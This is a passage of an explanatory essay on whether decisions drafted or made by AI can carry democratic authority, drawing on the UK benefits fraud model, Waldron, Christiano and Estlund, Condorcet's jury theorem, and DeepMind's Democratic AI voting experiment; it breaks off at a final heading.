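# Democratic authorization of decisions made by AI

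## How voters authorize decisions they never see

Through democratic authorization, voters give other people the power to make decisions that bind everyone. In a representative democracy, most voters do little more than choose a legislature. The legislature gives powers to ministers, ministers act through officials, and officials rely on contractors and software, which now includes artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists call this sequence the chain of delegation. A decision at the end of this chain is supposed to carry authority because voters chose the people who passed the power down. Whether it still does when an AI system drafts, recommends or makes the decision depends on what gives delegated decisions their authority in ordinary cases.

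### One refusal, traced back

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for a repayable advance. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, has used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that such a request is fraudulent. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the riskiest requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Over three years employees turned down about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. A claimant whose request is declined may then be unable to pay the rent.

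The power to refuse came down in stages. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries that Kaare Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman edited, counts four: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Here, voters elected the Parliament that passed the Welfare Reform Act 2012, which created Universal Credit and put the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions in charge of it. (Why that vote should bind people who voted the other way is a dispute of its own.)

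A caseworker can refuse a claim on behalf of a Secretary of State who has never heard of the claimant. English judges explained why in 1943 in *Carltona*, a case about the wartime requisition of a factory. Kerr (2020), in the UK Supreme Court judgment *R v Adams*, quotes their reasoning that ministers have functions "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that responsible officials therefore normally exercise them under the minister's authority. According to FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' seminar notes, the official is the minister's "alter ego" and not strictly a delegate, so the caseworker's refusal is constitutionally the minister's own.

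Parliament has also expressly authorized software to make decisions. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* (1998), either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a benefit decision that falls to the Secretary of State. If a contractor may make the decision, the contractor's computer may too. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a similar Australian provision, which allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The British department does not use its permission for decisions on advances. "Real people always make the final call," a spokesperson said. The department gives the same assurance about a newer trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, which IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes.

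### What authorization is not

Authorization is a grant of power to decide, made by someone entitled to make it and within limits they can state. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) separate three questions about power: who may hold it, how they must use it, and for what ends. Authorization answers the first. In their example, a friend spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage the friend's money better, and you would do it kindly and carefully, but you still have no right to manage it.

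Whether a decision is accurate is therefore separate from whether it is authorized. Suppose the refused claimant was a fraudster, and a contractor's engineer noticed and quietly blocked the payment. The engineer was right but had no authority to decide. A caseworker with full powers who misreads a bank statement and refuses an honest person has made an authorized decision that is wrong. The ruling in *R v Adams* depended on this difference. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation let junior ministers sign such orders but, on the court's reading, only the Secretary of State could make them, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. Kerr held the order invalid for reasons unrelated to whether Adams had been involved in terrorism, and Adams's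 two convictions for trying to escape were quashed, 45 years after the second.

Fairness does not settle whether a decision is authorized. The department's analysis found that the advances model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although caseworkers then rejected the two groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred people aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. An officer with full authority under the Act may therefore be acting on unfair screening. Retraining the model could remove the disparity, but it would not give anyone more authority to refuse the claim.

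Public acceptance reflects people's opinions, which do not determine an official's power. A caseworker has the same power whether people approve of fraud checks or are angry about a refusal. Stone and Mittelstadt also give reasons to expect opinion to be a poor guide to automated systems in particular: such systems look objective, their owners often keep the workings secret, and people stop questioning services they use every day.

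Legality is the concept closest to authorization, because an official who exceeds the limits of a power acts both unlawfully and without authorization. But a caseworker whom the law empowers to refuse a claim may still break another law in doing so. A 2025 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, lists several ways this can happen, including failing to give adequate reasons and failing to consider equality. A valid statute may also come from people with no democratic right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose law against murder was well worth enforcing although the regime that enforced it was illegitimate. A benefit office under such a regime could lawfully refuse our claimant even though the people the regime governed had never had a say in who held power.

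### What every link needs

People and institutions can delegate only the power they hold. A department can hire a firm to build a model, but it has no authority to give the firm a choice that Parliament never gave the department, though in practice such choices pass to firms unnoticed. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over a decision that had belonged to the state.

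The power also needs a stated scope, which can be broad. A legislature that licenses insurers sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, but lets the company set each premium. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, lawmakers could treat automated systems the same way, setting general limits and leaving technical decisions to experts.

There also has to be an identifiable recipient, which is difficult when software makes the decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) holds that where a decision involves fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible consequences, the chain must end in a human decision-maker, because a chain that ends in an algorithmic system "has not been traced to anyone". Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* does make a person responsible for the computer, but that person may never have looked at the claim. The article in Counsel suggests that if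 a process runs with little human oversight, the responsibility that section 2 presumes may be missing and the decision may be unlawful. That reading seems right, because an officer who cannot check, stop or change the system is only nominally responsible for it.

Those who are given power must report back to those who gave it. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures. That statement may well be true, since the advances model sends requests to an employee for review and not to investigators. But a member who relied on it would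 not learn that the model exists. Select committees have obtained more information. Machine learning was on the agenda for the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling benefit fraud and error* session with the department's most senior official, who disclosed the 7,000 rejections and a direct saving of less than £5 million over three years in a letter to the committee. Trendall reports that the department has also published a transparency record for the model, but withheld details from 17 fields, saying they could help fraudsters.

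Reports are of little use unless someone can act on them. Claimants can appeal against many benefit decisions, managers can retrain or withdraw a model, and voters can dismiss a government. A supplier that the state cannot do without is harder to remove. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found the public sector dependent on a few large technology companies, naming Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and judged the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. A minister may have the legal right to end such a contract but no practical way to keep the service running without the supplier.

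### Four roles for AI

How far an AI system disturbs these arrangements depends on the job it does.

| Role | What the system does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Scores, sorts or recommends; a person decides | Britain's model for Universal Credit advances |
| Drafter | Writes a text that an authorized body adopts or rejects | The city ordinance that ChatGPT wrote in Porto Alegre, Brazil |
| Decider of single cases | Applies a policy to one person or firm | Australia's Robodebt scheme for welfare debts; home-care hours in Arkansas; Sweden's statute on automated decisions by local councils; the French ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules; Albania's AI minister, whose announced task was to award public contracts |
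| Chooser of policy | Sets the aims, or the rules that serve them | An experiment in which an AI designed rules for sharing money and players voted on them; the American doctrine on what Congress may delegate; the 2026 dispute over handing policy choice to AI |

Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, draw the important line between deciding cases and choosing policy. Citizens authorize a parliament directly, and the parliament mandates agencies to carry out its decisions. They think an AI system could perhaps hold a mandate, and they see no objection in principle to an agency using AI to grant or deny welfare applications within an established legal framework. But in their view an AI system could not be the authorized body itself, because the people who live under the rules ought to settle the community's aims together.

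The boundary is less clear in practice than in the table. The advances model is only advisory, but someone had to set the score above which a request goes to a caseworker. Setting that threshold is a policy choice, even if it looks technical, because it determines how many honest claimants come under suspicion for each fraud that staff catch.

How the software gets its rules also matters. In fixed-rule software, programmers write the rules, such as "refuse if savings exceed the legal limit", and anyone with access to the code can compare them with the statute. In a system that learns from data, nobody writes the rule. Developers choose past examples and a target, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. The advances model learned this way from earlier fraudulent requests. Whoever authorizes such a system can specify its task, its data and the tests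 it must pass, but cannot read the rule it will apply. The department also plans to retrain the model, which may change the rule without a new grant of power. Section 2 of the 1998 Act covers any "computer" and does not distinguish between the two kinds of software.

Rules that people can read can still produce bad results when they are automated. The UK Department for Work and Pensions told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it automated only "rules-based processing steps" and left decisions to the Secretary of State. But JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) found that automation was in many cases causing significant errors. Outsiders struggled to explain these errors because the department disclosed little about its algorithms.

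### The right comparison

Voters did not choose the advances model's threshold, just as they did not choose section 2 or the caseworker's training manual. Party platforms bundle taxes, hospitals, immigration and benefits into a single vote, so someone who backs a party for its health policy also gets its benefits minister. Most voters know little of the detail and have little reason to learn it, since one vote hardly ever changes the result. Stone and Mittelstadt, who follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny here, want elections to work as mandates for policies, with clear proposals and informed voters. They concede this is hard to achieve and treat authorization as a matter of degree.

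Research on delegation is no more encouraging. Pospíšilová reviewed studies that treat politicians as agents of the voters and notes that most examine every link except the one between voters and representatives, for which she thinks the model is too simple. In Norwegian farm policy, according to Rommetvedt and Veggeland, minority governments, members of parliament with more extreme views than their voters, and organized interests inside policy-making may together widen the gap between what voters want and what they get, though only under certain conditions. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, Strøm (2000) lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the standing disadvantages of parliamentary government. Ordinary administration also produces many errors. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarizing a Public Accounts Committee report, puts official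 error in British benefits in 2024–25 at £1.0 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. The department has published no analysis of the causes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the error came from staff and how much from software.

An AI system in the chain of delegation should therefore be compared with the human delegation it joins or replaces, not with an assembly of citizens deciding each claim. Voters never approved how a caseworker reaches decisions either, so anyone who rejects the model merely for lacking that approval would have to reject the caseworker too.

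AI does not always compare well with human agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that administrative law limits agencies sharply even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts, and an AI system has no claim to an agency's standing without comparably strong limits. In a chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues find that government by human experts and decisions by AI both promise efficient, evidence-based results, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. A fault in a shared program can also harm everyone whose claim passes through it, not just the people on one caseworker's caseload. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the department's automated processes, most of them probably much simpler than the advances model, had handled 44.46 million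 claims.

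## Why a majority's decision binds those who disagree

The Welfare Reform Act 2012 binds people equally whether they voted for or against the governing parties. Few of them ever agreed to obey whatever Parliament passed. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that anyone who enjoys a state's benefits thereby consents to its rule. Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that people could then consent without realizing it, which defeats the purpose of requiring consent.

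Philosophers who abandon consent as an explanation often appeal to the vote itself. According to pure proceduralism, a decision is legitimate because the procedure was fair, whatever the quality of the result. According to epistemic proceduralism, it is legitimate because it came from an acceptable procedure that tends to decide better than chance. If only fairness counts, the fact that an AI gives better answers than voters doesn't justify replacing them with it, but if accuracy also counts, it might. Jeremy Waldron, Thomas Christiano and David Estlund have each given an influential account of why votes bind, though only Estlund's fits neatly into one of these two categories.

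### Equal weight for each view

Waldron begins with what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that these are two facts about modern societies: citizens feel the need for a common course of action, and they disagree about what it should be. For example, a country has to run one benefits system even though its people disagree about what a fair one would look like.

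People also disagree about justice itself, so they cannot choose a procedure by asking which one produces just laws. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999), imagines a libertarian and a social democrat designing a constitution together. The libertarian wants procedures that will protect free markets, and the social democrat wants ones that will reduce inequality. To agree on which results to aim for, they would already need a procedure for settling disagreements, and they could not have chosen that procedure by its results.

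Waldron's next premise is that respecting people as holders of rights means trusting them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. The same ability equips them to help make laws. So when a society needs a common decision, everyone has a right to take part on equal terms, and majority rule fulfills that right by giving each person's view the same weight. A losing voter has had as much say as anyone else, and overruling the count would give somebody's view extra weight.

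A correct decision can still wrong the people who should have made it. Waldron supposes that British politicians cannot agree on an electoral system, so the Queen imposes one, which happens to be the most democratic option. New Zealand settled the same question with two referendums. The Queen's answer may be just as good, but the British would have lost some self-government. If they had voted for a worse system, they could at least say that they had made their own mistake.

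Thomas Nagel, in *The Dignity of Legislation* (London Review of Books), objects that this idea of fairness is as controversial as the disputes it is supposed to settle. Someone who thinks that knowledgeable people should have more votes loses that argument before the voting starts. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, also denies that disagreement requires neutrality, and quotes Waldron's defense that any richer standard of equal respect would favor one contested view of what respect demands. Waldron suspects that only majority decision meets the remaining narrow standard, but doubts that anyone can prove it.

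Estlund finds a deeper problem in Waldron's view, which holds that political authority should be justifiable to each person but also that reasonable people disagree about nearly everything. If a reasonable objection defeats a claim to authority, no government has authority. Waldron could reply that a claim can be justifiable to people who still have reasonable objections to it, but then equal respect would no longer require a justification everyone could accept. In practice, the best defense of majority rule may be that rule by judges, monarchs or experts faces the same objections and also denies most people an equal part in decisions.

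The label "pure proceduralist" fits Waldron badly, though writers often use it. Waldron criticizes the pure proceduralist's "nonchalance" about individual rights and accepts that majority rule has no legitimacy where certain rights are missing. Nagel reports that Waldron also thinks large bodies can be wiser than small groups or single rulers, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. But in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, Waldron keeps this argument apart from the argument from fairness, which explains why people should put up with bad laws even if a crowd's wisdom gives them reason to expect good ones.

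### Equality that people can see

Christiano starts from the claim that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. *The Constitution of Equality*, a review of Christiano's 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how this leads to democracy. People live different lives, misjudge one another's interests, favor their own and make mistakes about morality, so they will disagree about what equal treatment requires, even if they all sincerely want it.

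Under these conditions, Christiano argues, a society must treat people as equals in a way they can see. Each person has an interest in correcting for other people's biases, in feeling at home in their society, and in being recognized as an equal. Even if officials design a benefits system that serves everyone equally, a claimant with a different idea of fairness cannot tell it from one that serves the officials' friends. An equal vote is easier to check, because the claimant can see that it counts for as much as anyone else's and that a later majority can change the rules.

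In Christiano's account, a majority's authority has limits. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, describes democracy's value as intrinsic but conditional, and compares it with pleasure, which is normally good in itself but not when a sadist enjoys someone's pain. A legislature has no authority to take away a blameless citizen's vote, even for one or two elections, because doing so destroys the equality that gave the legislature its authority. It also has no authority to pass laws that clearly violate basic liberties or leave people below an economic minimum. Courts may strike such laws down if they can do it reliably, and Christiano is unsure whether American courts can. Something is still lost when judges step in, because it would have been better for the legislature to decide properly.

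Christiano's main argument rests the authority of democratic decisions on voters' equal role in making them. Estlund contrasts theories of this kind with theories that need voters to decide well, so the argument is not epistemic proceduralism. It is not pure proceduralism either, because the content of a law can cancel its authority. Most unjust laws still bind on this account, including a tax that is too high for the poor or for the rich, because citizens have to argue about and vote on such matters.

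The argument works less well for people who have no vote. Christiano would give an equal say to those who share a "common world", in which they have roughly equal stakes. The reviewer asks why equal stakes should be necessary for an equal say if other people's decisions shape someone's whole life. Many of the non-UK nationals whose requests for Universal Credit advances come under review cannot vote in British general elections, so they have no vote to show them that Britain treats them as equals.

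### A procedure that beats a coin

By authority, Estlund means the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Legitimacy is the moral permission to issue and enforce them. The case for democracy's authority runs as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better judges of them.
2. No one may rule because of superior judgment unless every "qualified" point of view could accept that claim. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, but racist and vicious views do not.
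3. All qualified points of view can agree that just laws matter a great deal.
4. Citizens who reason together and then vote can do better than a random choice, and no undemocratic system could win general acceptance as a better route to justice.
5. It would therefore be wrong to refuse consent to such a system, and a wrongful refusal has no effect. People have the same duties as if they had agreed.

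Estlund offers the claim about undemocratic systems as a conjecture. The last step, that people who would be wrong to refuse authority are already bound by it, is harder to accept. If you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still may not take it. Estlund says authority is different because it only places people under a duty and does not touch their bodies or property. In one example, a friend who has often helped you asks you to help clean a garage under the friend's direction. If it would be wrong to say no, Estlund thinks you already have a duty to follow the friend's instructions. But that duty does not entitle the friend to force you. Governments do force people, so the permission to enforce laws needs a separate justification.

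A jury's verdict binds people who disagree with it. A jailer may not release a convicted prisoner just because the jailer thinks the jury got it wrong, and neighbors may not punish a defendant whom the jury acquitted. Even a mistaken verdict has this authority because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make juries fairly good at finding the truth. It would have none if juries decided at random. Similarly, Estlund thinks a citizen should pay a somewhat unjust tax that a working democracy has properly debated and passed.

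### Why not toss a coin?

If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses between the parties' candidates. This would be cheap, and it would treat everyone equally because nobody could influence the result. Estlund thinks nobody would accept laws made this way. In his view, we want governments to count people's opinions because we expect this to produce at least slightly better decisions than a coin toss would.

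The obvious reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, selects what most people think best. Waldron's principle gives each view equal weight rather than none. Christiano can add that a lottery ignores everyone's judgment, so it does nothing to correct biases or to show people that others take them seriously. Estlund answers that fairness alone cannot explain why political results should depend on people's opinions at all.

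That is a good objection to pure fairness, but it does not prove that accuracy is what needs to be added. Friends vote on where to eat because each of them has to eat there, even though they do not think any restaurant is the correct one. Accuracy matters more when a mistake can ruin someone's life. If we knew that juries reached the right verdict less often than a coin flip would, respect for the jurors would be a poor reason to keep people in prison.

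Estlund thinks that even when accuracy counts, being the most accurate does not entitle anyone to rule. He calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy" and thinks it confuses experts with bosses: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are allowed to operate on us mainly because we agree to it, not because they know medicine. Even if the pope could communicate directly with God, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, who have no reason of their own to accept it.

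A defender of expert rule can question who decides which views are qualified, and might add that doubting a proven expert is unreasonable too. Estlund points out that we have to draw a line somewhere, because a test that excluded nobody would give Nazis a veto. But we can agree to exclude Nazis and still not know how to treat people who distrust a system with an excellent record. AI makes this problem more pressing, since researchers can test a model on thousands of questions before anyone relies on it.

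### One machine against a thousand voters

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large group's majority can be very likely to be right even when each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority therefore has a 57.5% chance of being right, slightly better than each person alone.

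For any odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Larger groups do better if *p* is above one half and worse if it is below.

| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 | Majority of 10,001 |
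|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |

If each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is reliably right only when the group is large. Estlund gives the example of 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time, and says their majority is almost certain to be right. The probability is actually only about 73%.

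A machine that is right 95% of the time is much more accurate than a majority vote among 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, but about 270 such voters would match it. A majority vote among 1,001 would make fewer than one mistake per thousand questions, while the machine would make fifty. If accuracy were the only test and these assumptions held, a village with that many voters would not need the machine.

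Real voters do not make up their minds independently. Suppose the 1,001 voters get their opinions from three television channels, a third from each, and each channel is right 55% of the time. There are then only three opinions to count, and the majority is right 57.5% of the time. Or suppose voters think for themselves, but on one question in five, misleading news lowers everyone's accuracy to 45%. The majority will get nearly all of those questions wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time overall, and adding more voters will not help. The machine, at 95%, is more accurate than the majority in both cases. But consulting a thousand identical copies of it would not raise that figure, because they would all make the same errors.

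Estlund does not rest the case for democracy on Condorcet's theorem. Many political choices have more than two options, and a vote between two finalists cannot recover a better option eliminated earlier. Voters can also do worse than chance. In a racist society, for example, most people may be wrong about most questions involving race. Estlund puts more hope in public discussion, which lets people pool what they know, although it also makes their judgments less independent.

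All these percentages assume that someone can mark the answers. For many political questions there is no agreed answer key.

### What a more accurate machine could settle

In an invented example based on the earlier model for Universal Credit advances, a strict setting would catch 400 frauds a month and delay 600 honest claimants, while a lenient one would catch 200 frauds and delay 100 honest claimants. The accuracy of these forecasts is a question of fact, and staff could check them against what happens. But two people who accept every forecast can still disagree about whether catching 200 more frauds is worth delaying 500 more honest people, because that is a question of values. A machine could score 95% on that question only if whoever wrote the test had already decided which answer to count as correct.

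Under Waldron's argument, Parliament may consult a machine about the forecasts, much as it consults statisticians, and may stop when it likes. If people dispute the forecasts and a common decision depends on them, accuracy alone does not entitle the machine to settle the dispute. On the question of values, the machine is in the same position as the Queen. Even if there is a right answer and the machine finds it, people lose a decision that was theirs to make. Waldron allows a good result to count against that loss, so his argument does not show that the loss is always too great to justify replacing voters.

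Christiano elsewhere leaves citizens to choose aims and others to find the means, so he has a similar reason to welcome better forecasts. A machine that judged values well would pose some difficulty for his argument, because one purpose of an equal say is to correct for bias, and the machine might do that better than voters. On the reading in *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say*, Christiano's case also depends on the claim that individuals should have a right to advance what they take to be their interests. A machine that served people's interests while ignoring their opinions would deny them that right. People would also have trouble seeing that it treated them as equals, since they disagree about what equal treatment is.

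Estlund's theory is the most open to decisions made by machines. It requires democracy to be the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, even if some other procedure is more accurate. At present, people can reasonably doubt a machine's accuracy because a company chose its training data and its tests may not resemble the decisions it would make. A long public record could remove many doubts about its forecasts, and refusing to use it might then be hard to defend. But no record could show skeptics that the machine was right about values. Still, if every qualified point of view did come to trust its judgment about justice, it is hard to see what objection Estlund would have.

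Some researchers want software to preserve people's opinions and vote for them. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes attempts to train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict what a particular person would think of policies they have not seen. One project used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. Even if perfect predictions gave every opinion equal weight and produced the same result as a real vote, people would lose the chance to take part, and perhaps to change their minds. Lazar and Manuali would keep these models out of formal decisions where people disagree deeply, but think they could help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

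### Reasons people can inspect

Officials, rather than voters, make most decisions that affect people. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari argued in 2022 that machine learning can undermine the authority of these decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes up their argument and builds on Christiano's idea that people must be able to see that they count as equals. To check that officials are carrying out what elected lawmakers decided, people need access to reasons that connect the law to the facts of a case.

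Machine learning makes both difficult, because nobody can read the learned rule and it classifies people by their resemblance to past cases. This is like fining someone for driving a sports car because sports-car drivers often speed. That would clearly be wrong, but using the same statistics to decide where to put speed cameras would be less troubling. The Universal Credit model falls between these two uses, because a caseworker who refuses a request can point to a bank statement, but the claimant may never learn why the review started and has to wait for the money.

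People cannot explain all their judgments either. A police officer who compares a driver with the photograph on a license can say little more than that the faces match, and we should not require a fuller explanation from a camera that does the same job. The argument allows for such opaque systems if there are public reasons for adopting them and if appeals do not depend on similar systems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also calls for a framework that ordinary people can understand, without requiring anyone to dissect every output. This is more practical, but knowing why a department adopted a model does not tell you whether your case was decided lawfully. An appeal can determine that only if someone looks at the evidence again.

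Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that powerful people owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person a decision affects. Someone whose claim was correctly refused may have little to complain about, but everyone has an interest in who holds power and how they use it. Lazar compares authorization with consent, which does little good if people do not know what they are agreeing to or cannot tell whether it is still in force.

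In Lazar's example, a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. Neither you nor anyone else on the street can tell this person from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give these residents any authority, because a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the people in charge have a right to their power and are following the rules.

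For an AI system, this means explaining which rules it applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar people alike and whether a tiny change in the data would reverse its answer. There must also be a record of who authorized whom, all the way back to the public. Lazar does not ask for a technical account of the model's inner workings.

The litter example supports the record better than the rest, because a constable with a badge and an entry in a public register would have authority without explaining why this piece of litter mattered. Lazar has a separate argument for requiring reasons. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope might do well by luck, but would have less control over their life than someone who made the same choices and understood them. A community that relies on a model it cannot understand is in a similar position. This seems right, but it makes understanding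 a matter of degree, as Lazar accepts, and a large enough benefit could sometimes justify less of it.

We cannot demand reasons from everyone who exercises power. Voters in a secret ballot give none, and the result still binds. Officials do owe reasons, because they use power that belongs to other people. They do not need perfect insight into their own minds to give them. As Lazar points out, they can say what evidence they used, which procedure they followed and who gave them the power to decide.

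Some people would rather have accurate decisions than explained ones, just as a patient may sensibly choose a drug that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials, and that patients usually share their doctors' goals and have good reason to trust them. Government risk scores often lack these safeguards. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high score, nobody will find out what the defendant would have done if released. But Lazar's reply also implies that unexplained predictions are more acceptable where people can test them properly and trust those who use them.

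Secrecy can also be necessary, as the Department for Work and Pensions claims it is for the parts of its record on the advances model that it withheld. Lazar proposes explaining such systems to elected representatives in private, as a military might explain its use of AI. A parliamentary committee could then check the model without publishing its details. Claimants would have to trust the committee's conclusion, because its members could not tell them everything they had seen.

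## An AI that designed rules to win votes

When people disagree about values, nobody can mark a machine's answers right or wrong, but people can still vote on them. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at the AI company DeepMind in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They trained an AI to design a rule for sharing money and measured its success only by votes. People then played under this rule and a rival rule, and said which they preferred.

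### A game about sharing

Four strangers play online for real money. In each round, the randomly chosen "head" player receives 10 coins. The other three all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the game. These amounts stay the same throughout a game. Each player privately puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the players.

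Suppose the referee always divides the fund equally. Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but the player gets back only 0.4 because the fund is split four ways. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. In the experiment, contributions under equal division fell over the rounds.

Other rules pay people according to what they put in. The table compares three rules in a round where the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund starts at 11 coins and grows to 17.6.

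| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for their starting position, so their rule pays each poorer player twice as much as the head player here. The head player keeps 5 coins, gets 2.5 from the fund and ends with 7.5, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In games where the others had only 2 or 4 coins, head players never learned to contribute more under this rule, which left less money to share. The libertarian rule gives everyone a reason to contribute, since it returns 1.6 coins for each one contributed, but it preserves the starting inequality.

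### Simulated players and simulated votes

Training the AI took about ten million games, too many to play with people, so the researchers built simulated players from roughly 4,000 records of people playing earlier versions. Each simulated player was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, trained to predict how many coins a person would contribute next.

The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the early games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much a referee had paid them relative to the coins they started with. Let *R*(A) be a player's total payout over ten rounds under referee A, divided by the coins that player receives each round, and let *R*(B) be the same figure for referee B. A simulated player voted for A with probability

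1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.4 × (*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

The chance was 50% if both referees had paid the same, and 80% if A had paid more by one round's worth of the player's coins.

A separate network acted as the referee, setting each player's share of the fund in each round based on the players' coins and contributions. After every batch of simulated games, the training program adjusted this network to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won an earlier simulated tournament. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times, then froze the network and tested it on new people.

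### What the players chose

The players lived in Britain and the United States and could earn up to £8. They played ten rounds with equal division and ten under each of two referees, then voted for the referee they wanted for a short final game.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,768 | 54% |
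| A rule trained without human data | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The published paper gives 1,744 voters for the liberal egalitarian contest. The counts in its preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), add up to 1,768, which also fits the total number of participants.

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, since it paid players mainly for the fraction of their coins they contributed. But players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back, so a head player could no longer contribute a little and still collect something. Compared with the other rules, it struck a good balance between the total money earned and how equally players shared it.

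The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games with 244 new players, 62% of voters preferred the AI's rule to the human referees' choices. The human referees were less willing to give head players a very low share, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. They had far less practice at the game than the AI, but unlike the AI, they could remember who had held back in earlier rounds.

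After voting, players compared the two referees on seven questions. Their answers to "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" were by far the best predictor of their votes. Answers about fairness and about which referee would make everyone better off also predicted votes. So players voted mostly, but not entirely, for their own gain.

### A forecast of a vote

The preprint also reports how the simulated players voted, so it is possible to compare the forecast with the real result. These are the shares for the AI's rule against the liberal egalitarian one:

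| Coins given to each of the other three players | Simulated vote | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted a narrow win for the AI's rule every time. Real players gave the rule a large majority when everyone had 10 coins but voted it down when inequality was greatest. Chance may partly explain that defeat. The published paper combines the two most unequal versions, where the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote, and finds no reliable preference either way. But an analysis of the real votes also found influences that the voting formula had left out.

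If the researchers had relied on the forecast, they would have given players in the most unequal games a rule that most of them voted against, and nobody would have found out. Better simulations would make such mistakes rarer, but the players would still not get to decide which rule they played under.

### What the vote authorized

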